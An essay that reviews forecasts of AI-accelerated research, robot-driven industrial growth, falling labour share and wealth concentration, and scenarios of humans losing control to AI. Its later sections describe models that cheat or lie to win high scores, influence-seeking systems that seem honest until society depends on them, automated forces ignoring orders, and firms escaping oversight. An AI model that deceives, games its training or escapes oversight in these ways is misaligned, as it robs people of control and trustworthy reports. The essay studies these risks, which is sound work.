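The paper's conservative forecast is far above any of these figures. It assumes that developers can no longer scale up their training runs and that there is no software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software without extra compute. Each year, better algorithms still make AI thinking 2.5 times more efficient and the stock of chips for running AI doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million times in a decade. The paper calculates that technology would improve about 50-fold, which is more than 300 years of progress at the normal rate. With smooth growth, the figure is nearer 280 years.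 In the aggressive forecast, which includes the feedback loop, research effort grows a hundred trillion times.

The paper later gives its conservative figure as "ten billion-fold". This appears to be a slip, because five to the tenth power is just under ten million. The argument still holds, because ten million is thousands of times more than the model requires.

With a margin that wide, large errors in the growth rates are unlikely to change the conclusion. An error in the equation itself could more easily change it, and the equation assumes that research consists only of thinking.

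### Experiments, laboratories and waiting

Research also needs instruments, materials, volunteers and time. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and test two other equations. In one, thinking makes up 70% of research and physical inputs 30%, roughly the split in American research spending between labour and everything else. If laboratories do not grow, making a century of progress in a decade then takes about 7,000 times more thinking, rather than 620 times. The paper allows for 10,000 times more, which is still a thousandth of the increase in its conservative forecast.

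But this version assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, so enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of laboratories. With an elasticity of one half, which is within the range economists estimate for labour and capital, even unlimited thinking would raise total research input only 3.3 times, and progress would run about 2.5 times as fast after accounting for duplication. Increasing the amount of thinking ten-million-fold would achieve barely more than increasing it a thousandfold, so the size of the AI workforce, which is the focus of most of the paper, would hardly matter.

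The other equation describes a case where AI researchers first do whatever they can do in parallel, and the remaining work increasingly consists of waiting for one experiment to finish before starting the next. Each doubling of effort then adds the same fixed amount to growth. Ten million times the effort raises growth to 19.6% a year, about thirteen times the normal rate, but only at the end of the decade. The average speed-up over the ten years is about sevenfold, even if ideas do not get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case is no longer clear on this model.

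They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. One reason is that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance quickly enough to bring the average up to a century's worth even if medicine stands still. They acknowledge in a footnote that a field that gets much more productive can shrink as a share of the economy. This is Baumol's cost disease again, and it weakens the argument if progress means productivity. The argument is stronger if progress means the number of important inventions, including weapons, since those can change the world without accounting for much of its spending.

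Another reason is that abundant thinking would make each experiment more useful. AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing one study, learn more from old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. Laboratory capacity would also grow, because owners would have strong reasons to build more laboratories and hire people displaced from other jobs. This growth is the most important reply to the argument from an elasticity of one half, because physical capacity that doubles every year or two relieves the bottleneck, while better thinking about a fixed number of experiments relieves it only partly.

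AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is evidence for both sides. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experiments would have taken about 80 years to produce what it did in one. But a predicted shape does not explain how a protein behaves in the body, and drug developers still need details from laboratory work.

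### AI as normal technology

Even a finished invention has little effect until people use it. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, builds the best-known case for a slow transition on this point. By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity and the internet, will change the world over decades, through people and institutions that stay in charge of it.

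The essay distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products, each of which has its own speed limit. A model that passes the bar exam is an advance in methods, but lawyers' daily work differs from answering exam questions, and the parts that are hardest to test may also be the hardest to automate. Developers often learn what a product gets wrong only by using it in the real world, where mistakes can lose money or kill people. Self-driving cars took many years to improve because each stage of testing had to be safe enough to permit the next.

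Adoption is slowest where errors are most serious. Epic, a health-records company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Such failures give hospitals and regulators good reason to insist on evidence that takes years to collect.

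Organisations also have to change before they benefit. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little until they rebuilt the factory around many small motors, with new layouts and new jobs. This took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI is spreading much faster than earlier technologies. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

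They expect people to keep control because customers, insurers and courts penalise unreliable machines. As AI does more of the work, more jobs will consist of specifying, checking and supervising what it does. They also argue that people with good tools, including AI, are far more capable than people without them, so they reject the idea of AI quickly surpassing a fixed human level.

The essay describes hospitals, courts and old factories well but is less convincing about organisations whose whole business is software. AI came to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's own AI research within six months of 2026, and no regulator or outside customer had to approve the change. Competition could spread this practice elsewhere if new firms organised around AI from the start take business from old ones that are not. Electrification was also slow partly because people had to work out how to reorganise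 their factories. AI that could plan the reorganisation would remove some of that delay, but owners and staff would still need time to accept it.

Slow adoption also affects only part of MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim, which is about what people can build rather than how many people use it. Lags of a few years would delay the century in a decade but not prevent it. Some inventions also need very few adopters. A new pathogen could do its damage after one laboratory made it, while a new vaccine helps only when health services distribute it.

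### Robots that build robots

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect fast research to lead to what they call an industrial explosion. Today, adding machines to a factory brings smaller and smaller gains when there are too few people to operate, repair and supply them. If AI and dexterous robots could do those jobs, machines could mine ore, make parts, assemble more robots and build more factories. The industrial base would then expand itself without being slowed by a shortage of labour.

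*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that industrial output could double every few years or even every few months, based on how long factories take to produce goods worth as much as the factories themselves. It cites living things as evidence that doubling within days or weeks is physically possible, which would resemble the fastest of Hanson's projected growth modes. But bacteria build themselves from simple molecules in their surroundings, whereas a robot needs chips, motors, bearings and magnets from thousands of specialised plants, and if one of those plants cannot expand, neither can the rest. The biological comparison shows that fast replication is physically possible, but it is weak evidence of how soon engineers could achieve it.

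The obstacles are control and cost. In early 2025 the paper compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. Better AI should improve control, and mass production should lower costs. Solar panel prices, for example, have fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity rose more than 100,000-fold, which means prices fell about 27% each time capacity doubled. People would have to build the first capable robots, so the explosion would start gradually, perhaps with AI systems designing the robots and directing the human workers who assemble them.

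Energy supply limits growth, but the limit is far above current use. People use the equivalent of about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and the paper calculates that solar farms on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times current consumption. At today's efficiency, that allows fewer than seven doublings of output, so industry would reach that limit in under seven years if output doubled every year. Further growth would then depend on better efficiency or on energy from space.

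An industrial explosion would produce more goods and loosen the limits on research, since more chips and power stations allow more AI and more factories can make more laboratory equipment. It could also change which countries are strongest. A government that forces its population to save, or that ignores environmental damage, could reinvest more of each year's output and pull ahead of democracies that do neither, because a small difference in growth rates becomes a large difference in output after several doublings.

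### Science and growth in 2026

In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted that AI would speed up mathematics and computer science much more than fields that rely on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. By late 2026 AI did seem to be speeding up mathematics, where AI agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem in September.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because it needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a formal proof as soon as the AI has written it. In medicine, by contrast, a new drug still has to go through trials in people, and more thinking cannot shorten the time it takes to see whether the patients get better.

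National statistics are little help in judging between the growth models. Jones and Tonetti cite two estimates of what AI will add to annual productivity growth over the next decade: less than 0.1 percentage points from Daron Acemoglu, and 0.7 from Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Productivity growth regularly changes by more than that from year to year for other reasons, so a single good year could not show which estimate is right. World output is growing far more slowly than 30% a year, but neither camp expects explosive growth while people still do most tasks.

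GDP would also not register a result such as the Navier–Stokes proof, because nobody sells it. Even unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2% in a weak-link economy where software accounts for 2% of spending. However, unmeasured benefits are unlikely to be large enough to amount to explosive growth. Nordhaus estimated that leaving out the value of personal internet use had lowered measured productivity growth by just 0.04 percentage points a year.

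Computing's share of the economy may give an earlier signal than growth itself. In Nordhaus's figures, information equipment, software and other intellectual property made up about 5% of American private capital in 1960 and 10% in 2012. If AI can replace other inputs, that share should keep rising even as computing gets cheaper. A rush to build data centres would raise the share for a few years even if AI could not replace other inputs, so a rise that continued after construction slowed would be stronger evidence.

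## From 2017: automation and the ownership of wealth

If a growing share of an economy's income comes from machines, that share goes to their owners. For most people, who owns the machines matters at least as much as how fast the economy grows. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) described two main ways in which worker-replacing technology affects inequality. First, innovators may earn far more than their inventions cost them. Second, the technology changes what labour and capital are worth, so owners of capital who invented nothing can gain while people who live on wages lose.

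Korinek and Stiglitz also described two ways automation could cause unemployment. Some employers pay more than the going rate to keep staff motivated. If they will not cut that pay when machines get cheaper, they employ fewer people. Other workers are unemployed only while they move to a new occupation. They argued that, under plausible conditions, taxes could compensate those who lose out.

### Why the labour share could fall

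The labour share is the pay and benefits of workers divided by the value of what they help to produce. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital, which means everything productive besides labour, such as buildings, machines and software. What happens to the labour share as capital accumulates depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. In the standard formula, where σ is that elasticity:

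**capital income ÷ labour income = constant × (capital per worker)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)**

Suppose workers now receive 53% of income and capital per worker then grows:

| Elasticity (σ) | Labour share after tenfold growth | After hundredfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% | 99% |
| 1 | 53% | 53% |
| 2 | 26% | 10% |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 0.5, owners who accumulate machines mostly enrich the workers, because extra machines are of little use without more people to operate them. If the elasticity is 2, machines stay useful as their number grows, and their owners take most of the income.

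In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel use this distinction to reassess the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality keeps growing unless wars, taxes or spendthrift heirs interrupt it. They think he was wrong about the past. A review of 2,419 estimates found that capital has been a poor substitute for labour in the United States, and capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40%. But they expect his argument to hold in a future where robots build and run other robots, because capital would then easily replace labour.

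*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that workers displaced by AI may not find other work, as displaced workers always have before. Earlier machines took over physical tasks, and people moved to tasks that needed intelligence. AI takes over those tasks too, which may leave people no other kind of work to move to. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, argues the opposite because people created new kinds of valuable work after farm work declined, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. That precedent is real, but tractors could not do the new jobs, while a general-purpose AI might learn new jobs as quickly as people invent them.

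### What the figures show so far

The labour share of American business was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It was 63.9% in early 2000 (Popular Information, 2026). Pay and benefits across the whole economy made up 49.6% of national income in the same quarter, and 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

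AI cannot explain most of this. The average for the 2020s up to late 2025 had already fallen to 55.6%, according to Fortune (2026), and GDN Online attributes the long decline to factors such as weaker unions and globalisation. Revisions also make small changes hard to interpret. The official figure for the second quarter of 2026 was first 52.9%, then 52.8% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). That figure must since have been revised upward, because the third quarter is now the record low.

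Wages can rise even as workers' share of income falls. Over the year to the third quarter, workers' hourly pay rose 1.0% after inflation while output per hour rose 2.1%, so their share fell. The same could happen under much more advanced AI, provided people remained relatively better at some tasks.

### A worked example

The effect on inequality depends on how much more concentrated capital is than wages. The richest 1% of American households held 31.7% of all household wealth in late 2025, about as much as the bottom 90%, according to CBS News' *Wealth inequality in America just hit its widest gap*. The top tenth therefore held about 68%. If they also earn 30% of all wages, a round number chosen for illustration, and capital income is distributed in proportion to wealth, they receive 48% of all income at today's labour share. That is 30% of the 53% that goes to labour plus 68% of the 47%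 that goes to capital.

The gains from AI may go mainly to companies, and company ownership is more concentrated than wealth in general. A forum user, marcus, in *Richest 1% Has More Than The 90% At The Bottom, In USA*, reposted a Yahoo Finance article from April 2026 that put the top tenth's holding of shares and mutual funds at more than 87%. The last column uses that figure instead of 68%:

| Labour share | Top tenth's income, if capital income follows all wealth | If it follows share ownership |
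|---|---|---|
| 53% | 48% | 57% |
| 40% | 53% | 64% |
| 30% | 57% | 70% |
| 10% | 64% | 81% |
| 0% | 68% | 87% |

The changes between rows are more reliable than the levels, because some of the income that does not go to workers pays for taxes and for replacing old equipment. Each ten-point fall in the labour share raises the top tenth's share of national income by about four points, or nearly six in the last column. If the top tenth owned 30% of capital, matching their assumed share of wages, their share of income would stay the same even if the labour share fell to zero.

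The bottom half of households would suffer most. They hold 2.3% of wealth (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*), so with no wages and no redistribution their average income would be about 5% of the national average. The economy would have to grow about 22-fold before they earned what the average household earns today. Growth on that scale is possible in some models of full automation, but no amount of growth would give an income from capital to the roughly one quarter of Americans who have no wealth or owe more than they own.

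Trammell and Patel expect ownership to become more concentrated, because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Suppose two families each start with $1 million and earn 20% a year. One reinvests 90% of its income and the other reinvests half. After 30 years the first has about $143 million and the second about $17 million. Today, heavy saving by the rich eventually lowers returns and raises wages, but full automation would remove that correction. Small investors also have less access to the fastest-growing companies, since the fraction of American corporate capital in private firms has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

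Recent wealth figures partly fit this account. The top 0.1% of American households have gained $14.5 trillion since the end of 2019, about $10 trillion of it from shares and mutual funds, according to Mint's *The gap between the rich and the very, very rich*. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) links the boom in shares to AI. But the bottom half's wealth grew faster in percentage terms, from a very low base, and *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that income inequality fell slightly between 2022 and 2025. A fall in share prices would also reverse some of the concentration without any change in how much work is automated.

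### How far could it go?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income may rise but doubts that it will reach 100%. For that to happen, either machines must replace people perfectly in every task, or capital must keep growing without limit. Unlimited growth requires each additional machine to keep earning enough to cover its depreciation and give savers the return they require, however many machines already exist.

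Rapid progress makes this harder. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and investors want a 5% return. If the machine loses 10% of its value each year, it has to earn $15,000 a year. If better models make it lose 40%, it has to earn $45,000. Progress that makes AI a good substitute for workers also makes last year's AI obsolete. Albrecht describes a middle path in which capital's share of income settles at perhaps 50% to 70%. This is a good objection to the prediction that labour's share will disappear, but it is less reassuring about inequality. With capital's share at 70%, the top tenth in the worked example receive 57% of income, or 70% if returns are distributed in proportion to share ownership.

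People may also keep paying for things because a person made or performed them. Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) uses an example in which machine-made goods can give a person up to ten units of satisfaction and human work can add at most one. If everyone has one unit of each, only 9% of spending goes to human work. That share rises to 52% with five units of machine-made goods and 99% with ten, because by then another machine-made good adds almost nothing. Even a mild taste for human work could therefore keep the labour share high.

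Trammell still expects the labour share to fall towards zero. Land and beautiful beaches will also stay scarce, and people compete over some goods without ever having enough. An army's value depends on its strength relative to the enemy's, so governments may keep buying robots long after households have all they want. Human performances also take up time that the audience could spend on better entertainment. Total American spending on arts, entertainment and recreation is currently 1.1% of GDP. Even a sizeable labour share would do little for everyone else if a few famous performers earned most of the money.

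Other critics question whether ownership would mean much in such a world. Thompson replied to Trammell and Patel in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. According to Slashdot's summary, he finds it contradictory to imagine AI that can do everything while property law stays the same. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, points to the unstated assumption that people survive and thrive alongside such machines. Both objections limit what the economic argument can establish. Courts and police enforce a shareholder's claim, so the value of a share depends on who controls them.

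### Which companies would gain?

The labour share of income could fall to 30% with the profits going either to a handful of AI developers or to millions of firms that use AI. This matters because a concentrated industry can bargain with governments in ways that scattered shareholders cannot.

Carvalho describes how developers could capture the gains. A firm dismisses its accountants and reorganises its work around an AI model. Once the firm can no longer go back, the developer raises the price and takes most of the savings. This works only if there are few developers and they do not undercut each other. Carvalho thinks governments might help create these conditions by exempting AI companies from some rules, financing them and limiting competition for national security. With cheap capital, the companies could then buy their suppliers and many of their customers.

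If capable AI is cheap to build, profits would move away from the companies that build it. During the internet boom of the 1990s, investors expected companies such as Cisco, which sold network equipment, to earn the most, but platforms such as Google and Amazon gained more. The makers of AI applications could profit in the same way. Chipmakers gain when many developers compete for a limited supply of chips, and cloud companies gain when data centres are scarce and models are interchangeable. If competition is strong at every stage, users get most of the benefit through lower prices.

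AI companies' accounts from late 2026 show enormous sales but not yet monopoly profits. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, twelve times what it had been a year earlier. Anthropic had also committed to spend about $895 billion in future, mostly on computing and infrastructure, or 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Few newcomers could make such commitments, which helps protect the leaders from competition. The commitments also mean that much of the money goes to the owners of chips and data centres. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, and The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reported a loss of $10.9 billion at OpenAI.

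Customers can also switch providers. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's new model third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). As a coding agent, it roughly matched Anthropic's best model at about half the cost per task. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind, and the price of a given level of ability has been falling fast.

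This looks more like an expensive race among a few large firms than a monopoly. Losses do not rule out a monopoly later, since a company may accept them to outlast its rivals. A better test of monopoly is whether a developer can raise the price of an existing model and keep its customers. A lead of a few months would matter more if AI progress accelerated.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

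On average, poor countries have grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years because they could import equipment and know-how and employ underused workers more productively. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would end this advantage, and that income per person would then depend mainly on how much capital a country already had. Natural resources would help some countries, but they earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

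One country could also pull far ahead of other rich ones if it kept a higher growth rate for long enough. A country that produces a quarter of world output and grows 3% a year while everyone else grows 2% would take about 113 years to produce more than all the others combined. If it grew 30% a year and the others grew 10%, it would take less than seven years. Robot factories could make such a gap self-reinforcing by attracting foreign investment, since their owners would not need to build them near skilled workers.

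But the limits Hanson saw on a leading project also apply to countries. Rivals may copy the technology, and the leader may depend on them for chips, minerals or manufacturing equipment. A country that withheld AI from all others would lose customers and give those countries a strong reason to cooperate against it.

The United States has a large lead over China in computing power. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) reports that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

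A comparison of two sites does not show the overall gap between the two countries, and Chinese developers have produced the best open-weight models with less compute. Huawei's chips are also in commercial use. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said in December that the chips already handled substantial traffic for one of its models, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The gap would matter most if progress came to depend on running huge numbers of automated researchers, because they need chips as well as good software. It would matter less if China expanded its chip production before that happened.

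For most countries, dependence on American AI is a more immediate prospect than being outgrown by one giant economy. Carvalho compares a cut-off of AI services to a national strike that a foreign company could call. A country whose hospitals, banks and ministries ran on American models would find it hard to refuse American demands. Cheap open-weight models would weaken that threat because each country could run them itself.

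### When wealth becomes political power

A billionaire who cannot stop a majority from raising taxes has limited power. Carvalho expects AI owners to seek influence through familiar means such as lobbying, political donations and control of the media, and through a new one, denying critics access to good AI or secretly giving them a worse version.

Governments would also come to depend on the owners for money. When wages fall, income tax revenue falls just as more people need support, so the state has to tax companies and capital instead. Carvalho thinks the AI industry would use this dependence to influence what the state pays for. Workers would lose leverage. European elites in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries accepted wider voting rights and public services partly because strikes and riots threatened them and their factories. Owners of automated factories would have less to fear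 from strikes, and police robots could make riots less dangerous to them too, which brings the problem close to an outright seizure of power.

Trammell and Patel reply that redistribution should get easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn partly to encourage work, and that reason disappears when machines do the work. If the labour share were zero and the state took 30% of all income and divided it equally, the top tenth's share in the worked example would fall from 68% to 51%, close to its share today, and the bottom half's would rise from 2.3% to nearly 17%. A public fund that owned 30% of all capital and paid everyone the same dividend would have the same effect, if private owners held the rest in today's proportions. But whoever controlled the fund would control a large part of the economy, so it would need protection from the government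 of the day.

Collecting the tax is harder than calculating it, because investors can move capital abroad. If all new investment goes to a low-tax country, that country will have twice as much capital as its rival after about a decade at a 5% return, or after a year at a 100% return. Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to coordinate their taxes on capital, but a country that refused might grow so quickly that the others could no longer punish it.

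Albrecht objects that taxing capital hurts workers as long as they use machines, because lower returns reduce investment, which leaves fewer machines per worker and lowers wages. Voters have the most bargaining power while employers still need their labor, but that is also when a tax on capital would reduce their pay the most.

A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, avoids part of the problem because it does not discourage saving. It would support the incomes of people without capital. But the richest savers could keep buying up more of the economy, so the tax would do much less to limit their political power.

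## From 2019: how competition could move decisions to machines

Owning AI gives people control only if the AI does what they want and they can tell whether it does. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described how both conditions could fail without machines rebelling.

Christiano expected machine learning to get better at persuading people much faster than at informing them, because success at persuasion is easier to measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It can't use this method to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick test shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it depends on such tests.

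Institutions have the same problem because they make decisions using proxies, figures that stand in for what they want. A police force wants people to be safe, but it counts complaints and asks people how safe they feel. With ordinary methods, preventing crime is one of the best ways to improve those numbers. A much more powerful search will also find easier ways, such as hiding failures and discouraging complaints. In Christiano's account, companies end up profiting by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, while advisers persuade investors that their money is doing good when it isn't. People notice at first and fix the measures. Eventually the fixes become too complicated for people to design, so they leave that job to machines, which optimize for yet another measure.

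The forum post *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether this is likely enough to worry about. In its summary, the argument holds only if the gap between easy and hard goals is much wider for machine learning than for people and their institutions. The evidence since 2019 is mixed. Chatbots handle vague requests far better than a strict reading of the argument would suggest. But Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, reports that training still produces models that pursue high scores, sometimes by cheating or lying, and that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

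Christiano also described a more sudden ending. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that seeks influence would try to score well to get more important work. Such a system would look just like an honest one until society depended on so many machines that society could not recover if they failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then cause cascading failures, or generals might find their automated forces ignoring orders. In 2019 Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. By November 2026 a sudden takeover had become his main concern, and he put its chance at about 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

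### Firms that trade with each other

Christiano's institutions go wrong because they pursue bad measures. The AI researcher Andrew Critch put more weight on competition. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch told a story about a "production web" of automated companies, in which most steps have an ordinary motive:

| What happens | What drives it |
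|---|---|
| Managers let software run their staff and workflows | Higher profits |
| Companies in nearly every industry do the same | Fear of falling behind |
| Automated firms trade mostly with each other | Faster deals |
| Software and robots replace the remaining workers, who get generous retirement packages | Lower costs and more speed |
| The firms abandon human-run banks for digital currencies | Impatience with slow payments |
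| Regulators lose track of the firms, and courts find no harm to consumers | Missing records, and cheap, plentiful goods |
| The firms stop serving people and use up farmland, water and oxygen | Production goals that no longer require human customers |

Critch then changed the details of the story but kept the ending. In one version, engineers automate their own jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. But countries with looser rules start to boom, and the stricter ones relax their rules or fall behind. Critch compares the process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Similarly, shutting down one automated company would only let another take its place.

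Competition explains the early steps well, but not why firms would keep producing after they stopped serving anyone. In the story, they continue because their real objectives are huge networks of parameters that training tuned for productive business and that nobody can correct any more. A fully automated firm whose AI still worked for its shareholders could trade with the other firms just as efficiently and spend the profits as the shareholders wished. The extinction at the end therefore requires more than competition. Either the firms' AI no longer serves its owners, or the owners fail to protect things nobody owns, such as the air. Fishing fleets with obedient crews have emptied parts of the sea in the same way.

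### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) generalised these worries in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They ask why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another is that none of them could run without people, so they have had to keep people alive, educated and reasonably willing to take part. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without people.

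If AI can do the work, both reasons weaken, and people can lose influence without anyone seizing power. Each company, ministry or household replaces a person with AI where that is cheaper or better, and human influence shrinks a little each time. This process is called gradual disempowerment.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and most consumers have money to spend because somebody needs their work. If wages dwindle, businesses have less reason to make what people want. Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures that could reduce wages. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't. Employers have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people, but face few equivalent costs for software. Once workers expect machines to take over a skill, fewer of them learn it, which leaves employers even more reliant on machines.

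The outcome could be mild or severe. Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" for the mild case, in which people live well on dividends or state benefits while AI systems make most economic decisions and use most of the resources. In the severe case, "absolute disempowerment", AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities, even though the economy looks rich. Early prosperity would not show which outcome was coming, because in their simplified model wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete.

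Their account of culture borrows from evolution. Customs and beliefs spread from person to person, and one that ruined the community that held it usually died out with that community, which limited how harmful a lasting belief could be. That limit would weaken if AI systems could write, recommend and discuss ideas among themselves. AI could also try out conspiracy theories and addictive entertainment much faster than people could learn to resist them.

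Kulveit and colleagues' early example is Sydney, an erratic and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Users then found that a few lines of prompting would produce the same persona in other companies' models. The harm was small. Sydney spread mostly because people found it fascinating and shared it, so the case is weak evidence that ideas can already spread without people. The milder danger is clearer from the comparison with Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence over the states around them.

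The argument about states draws the most on history. Kulveit and colleagues cite research that links rulers' need for taxpayers, soldiers and officials to the spread of schooling and political rights. A ruler who mistreats the communities that soldiers and police come from also risks a coup. AI could instead generate the tax revenue, watch the population and replace soldiers and police. Laws might also become too complex for citizens to understand without an AI to interpret them.

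The closest thing to a test is the "rentier state", which lives off oil or similar income and can therefore neglect its citizens. Norway is an exception. It has exported oil for half a century and remained a democracy, though its democratic institutions are older than its oil industry and it still relies on its people's work and taxes. Being needed is not enough to protect people either, since slave owners depended completely on the people they enslaved. People are safer when they are both needed by those in power and able to refuse, and AI threatens this combination.

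### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies, governments and public opinion can influence one another for harm as easily as for good. A government could tax companies that stopped serving people and share out the money, and public opinion could correct a government that went wrong. But for decades, tobacco companies used their money to sway both governments and public attitudes to smoking.

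The best example is redistribution. If wages disappear, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would solve the immediate problem, but it would also weaken a check on government. Governments have been kept accountable partly because they needed taxes that citizens could threaten to withhold. Under this arrangement, people would depend on the state for their income, and the state, with automated police and offices, would depend less on them.

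Other remedies also reduce one risk while increasing another. A government that protects people from manipulative AI media gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control over the government limits that power but makes the government easier to influence through the same media.

Correction could still succeed. Tobacco companies delayed controls on smoking, but doctors, campaigners and voters eventually won high taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free workplaces in many countries. They succeeded because politicians still needed their support and because they had decades to act. While people still had leverage in one area, they could use it to protect their leverage in others, for example by requiring police officers or judges to be human. The time they had to do this would depend on how quickly other changes were happening.

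### Decisions at ten times the speed

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century happening ten times as fast, with people thinking no faster than before. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts about 31 hours. President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles on the morning of 16 October 1962 and announced a naval blockade on the evening of 22 October. Several of his advisers first favoured air strikes, and it took days of argument to settle on the blockade. At ten times the pace, he would have had less than 16 hours, with no time to sleep on the decision.

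AI advisers could help a president do more in 16 hours by comparing options, searching the intelligence and drafting messages within minutes. But the president would have more time to read the advice than to check it, so would in practice be choosing whether to trust the machine.

Not every crisis would speed up this much. Diplomats can agree to extend a deadline, and people can negotiate only so fast. The pace in 1962 depended partly on how quickly Soviet crews could get the missiles ready and ships could cross the Atlantic, so the replay is most realistic where the timetable depends on factories, weapons and software.

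Speed also changes the cost of human approval in ordinary business. Suppose a project takes nine days of work, and then a manager needs one day to check it:

| Speed of the work | Time with the manager's check | Time without it | Advantage of skipping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 10 days | 9 days | 1.1 times as fast |
| 10 times faster | 1.9 days | 0.9 days | 2.1 times as fast |
| 100 times faster | 1.09 days | About 2 hours | 12 times as fast |

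Because the manager's speed doesn't change, a check that was once a minor delay comes to take up nearly all of the project's time, and a competitor that skips it gains far more than before. Companies can reduce the delay, for example by checking only a sample of decisions or only the most important ones, and in some markets customers care more about reliability than speed. But any firm competing mainly on speed would be at a growing disadvantage if it kept a person in charge.

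Keeping a person involved may achieve little. Critch illustrates this with two versions of a "flash war". In the first, two countries build systems that detect an attack and retaliate automatically. In the second, officers decide, but they have public orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. One false alarm leads to catastrophe in both. The officers could prevent it only if they had the time, information and permission to doubt the machine.

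### Could the owners of obedient AI stay in charge?

Christiano presented his story as what happens when developers fail to make AI systems reliably do what their owners ask, so it would be much less of a concern if they succeeded. Kulveit and colleagues, however, think society could drift away from what people want even if every system followed its instructions.

Two governments with perfectly obedient armies can still get into an arms race that neither wants. Likewise, obedient AI gives each owner what that owner asks for, which may differ from what all the owners would have agreed on together. But AI could also make agreement easier by finding compromises and checking that everyone keeps to them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests at machine speed.

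They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy to show that wealth does not guarantee influence. The aristocracy was rich and powerful when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Its wealth was mostly in land, which makes the example less worrying. Somebody who owned a share of every company, including new ones, would have kept up much better. A more serious difficulty is that shareholders have to understand what their companies are doing. An owner who needs one AI to explain the accounts of a company run by another is relying on both. And even if owners did keep control, people with little or no property would not share in it.

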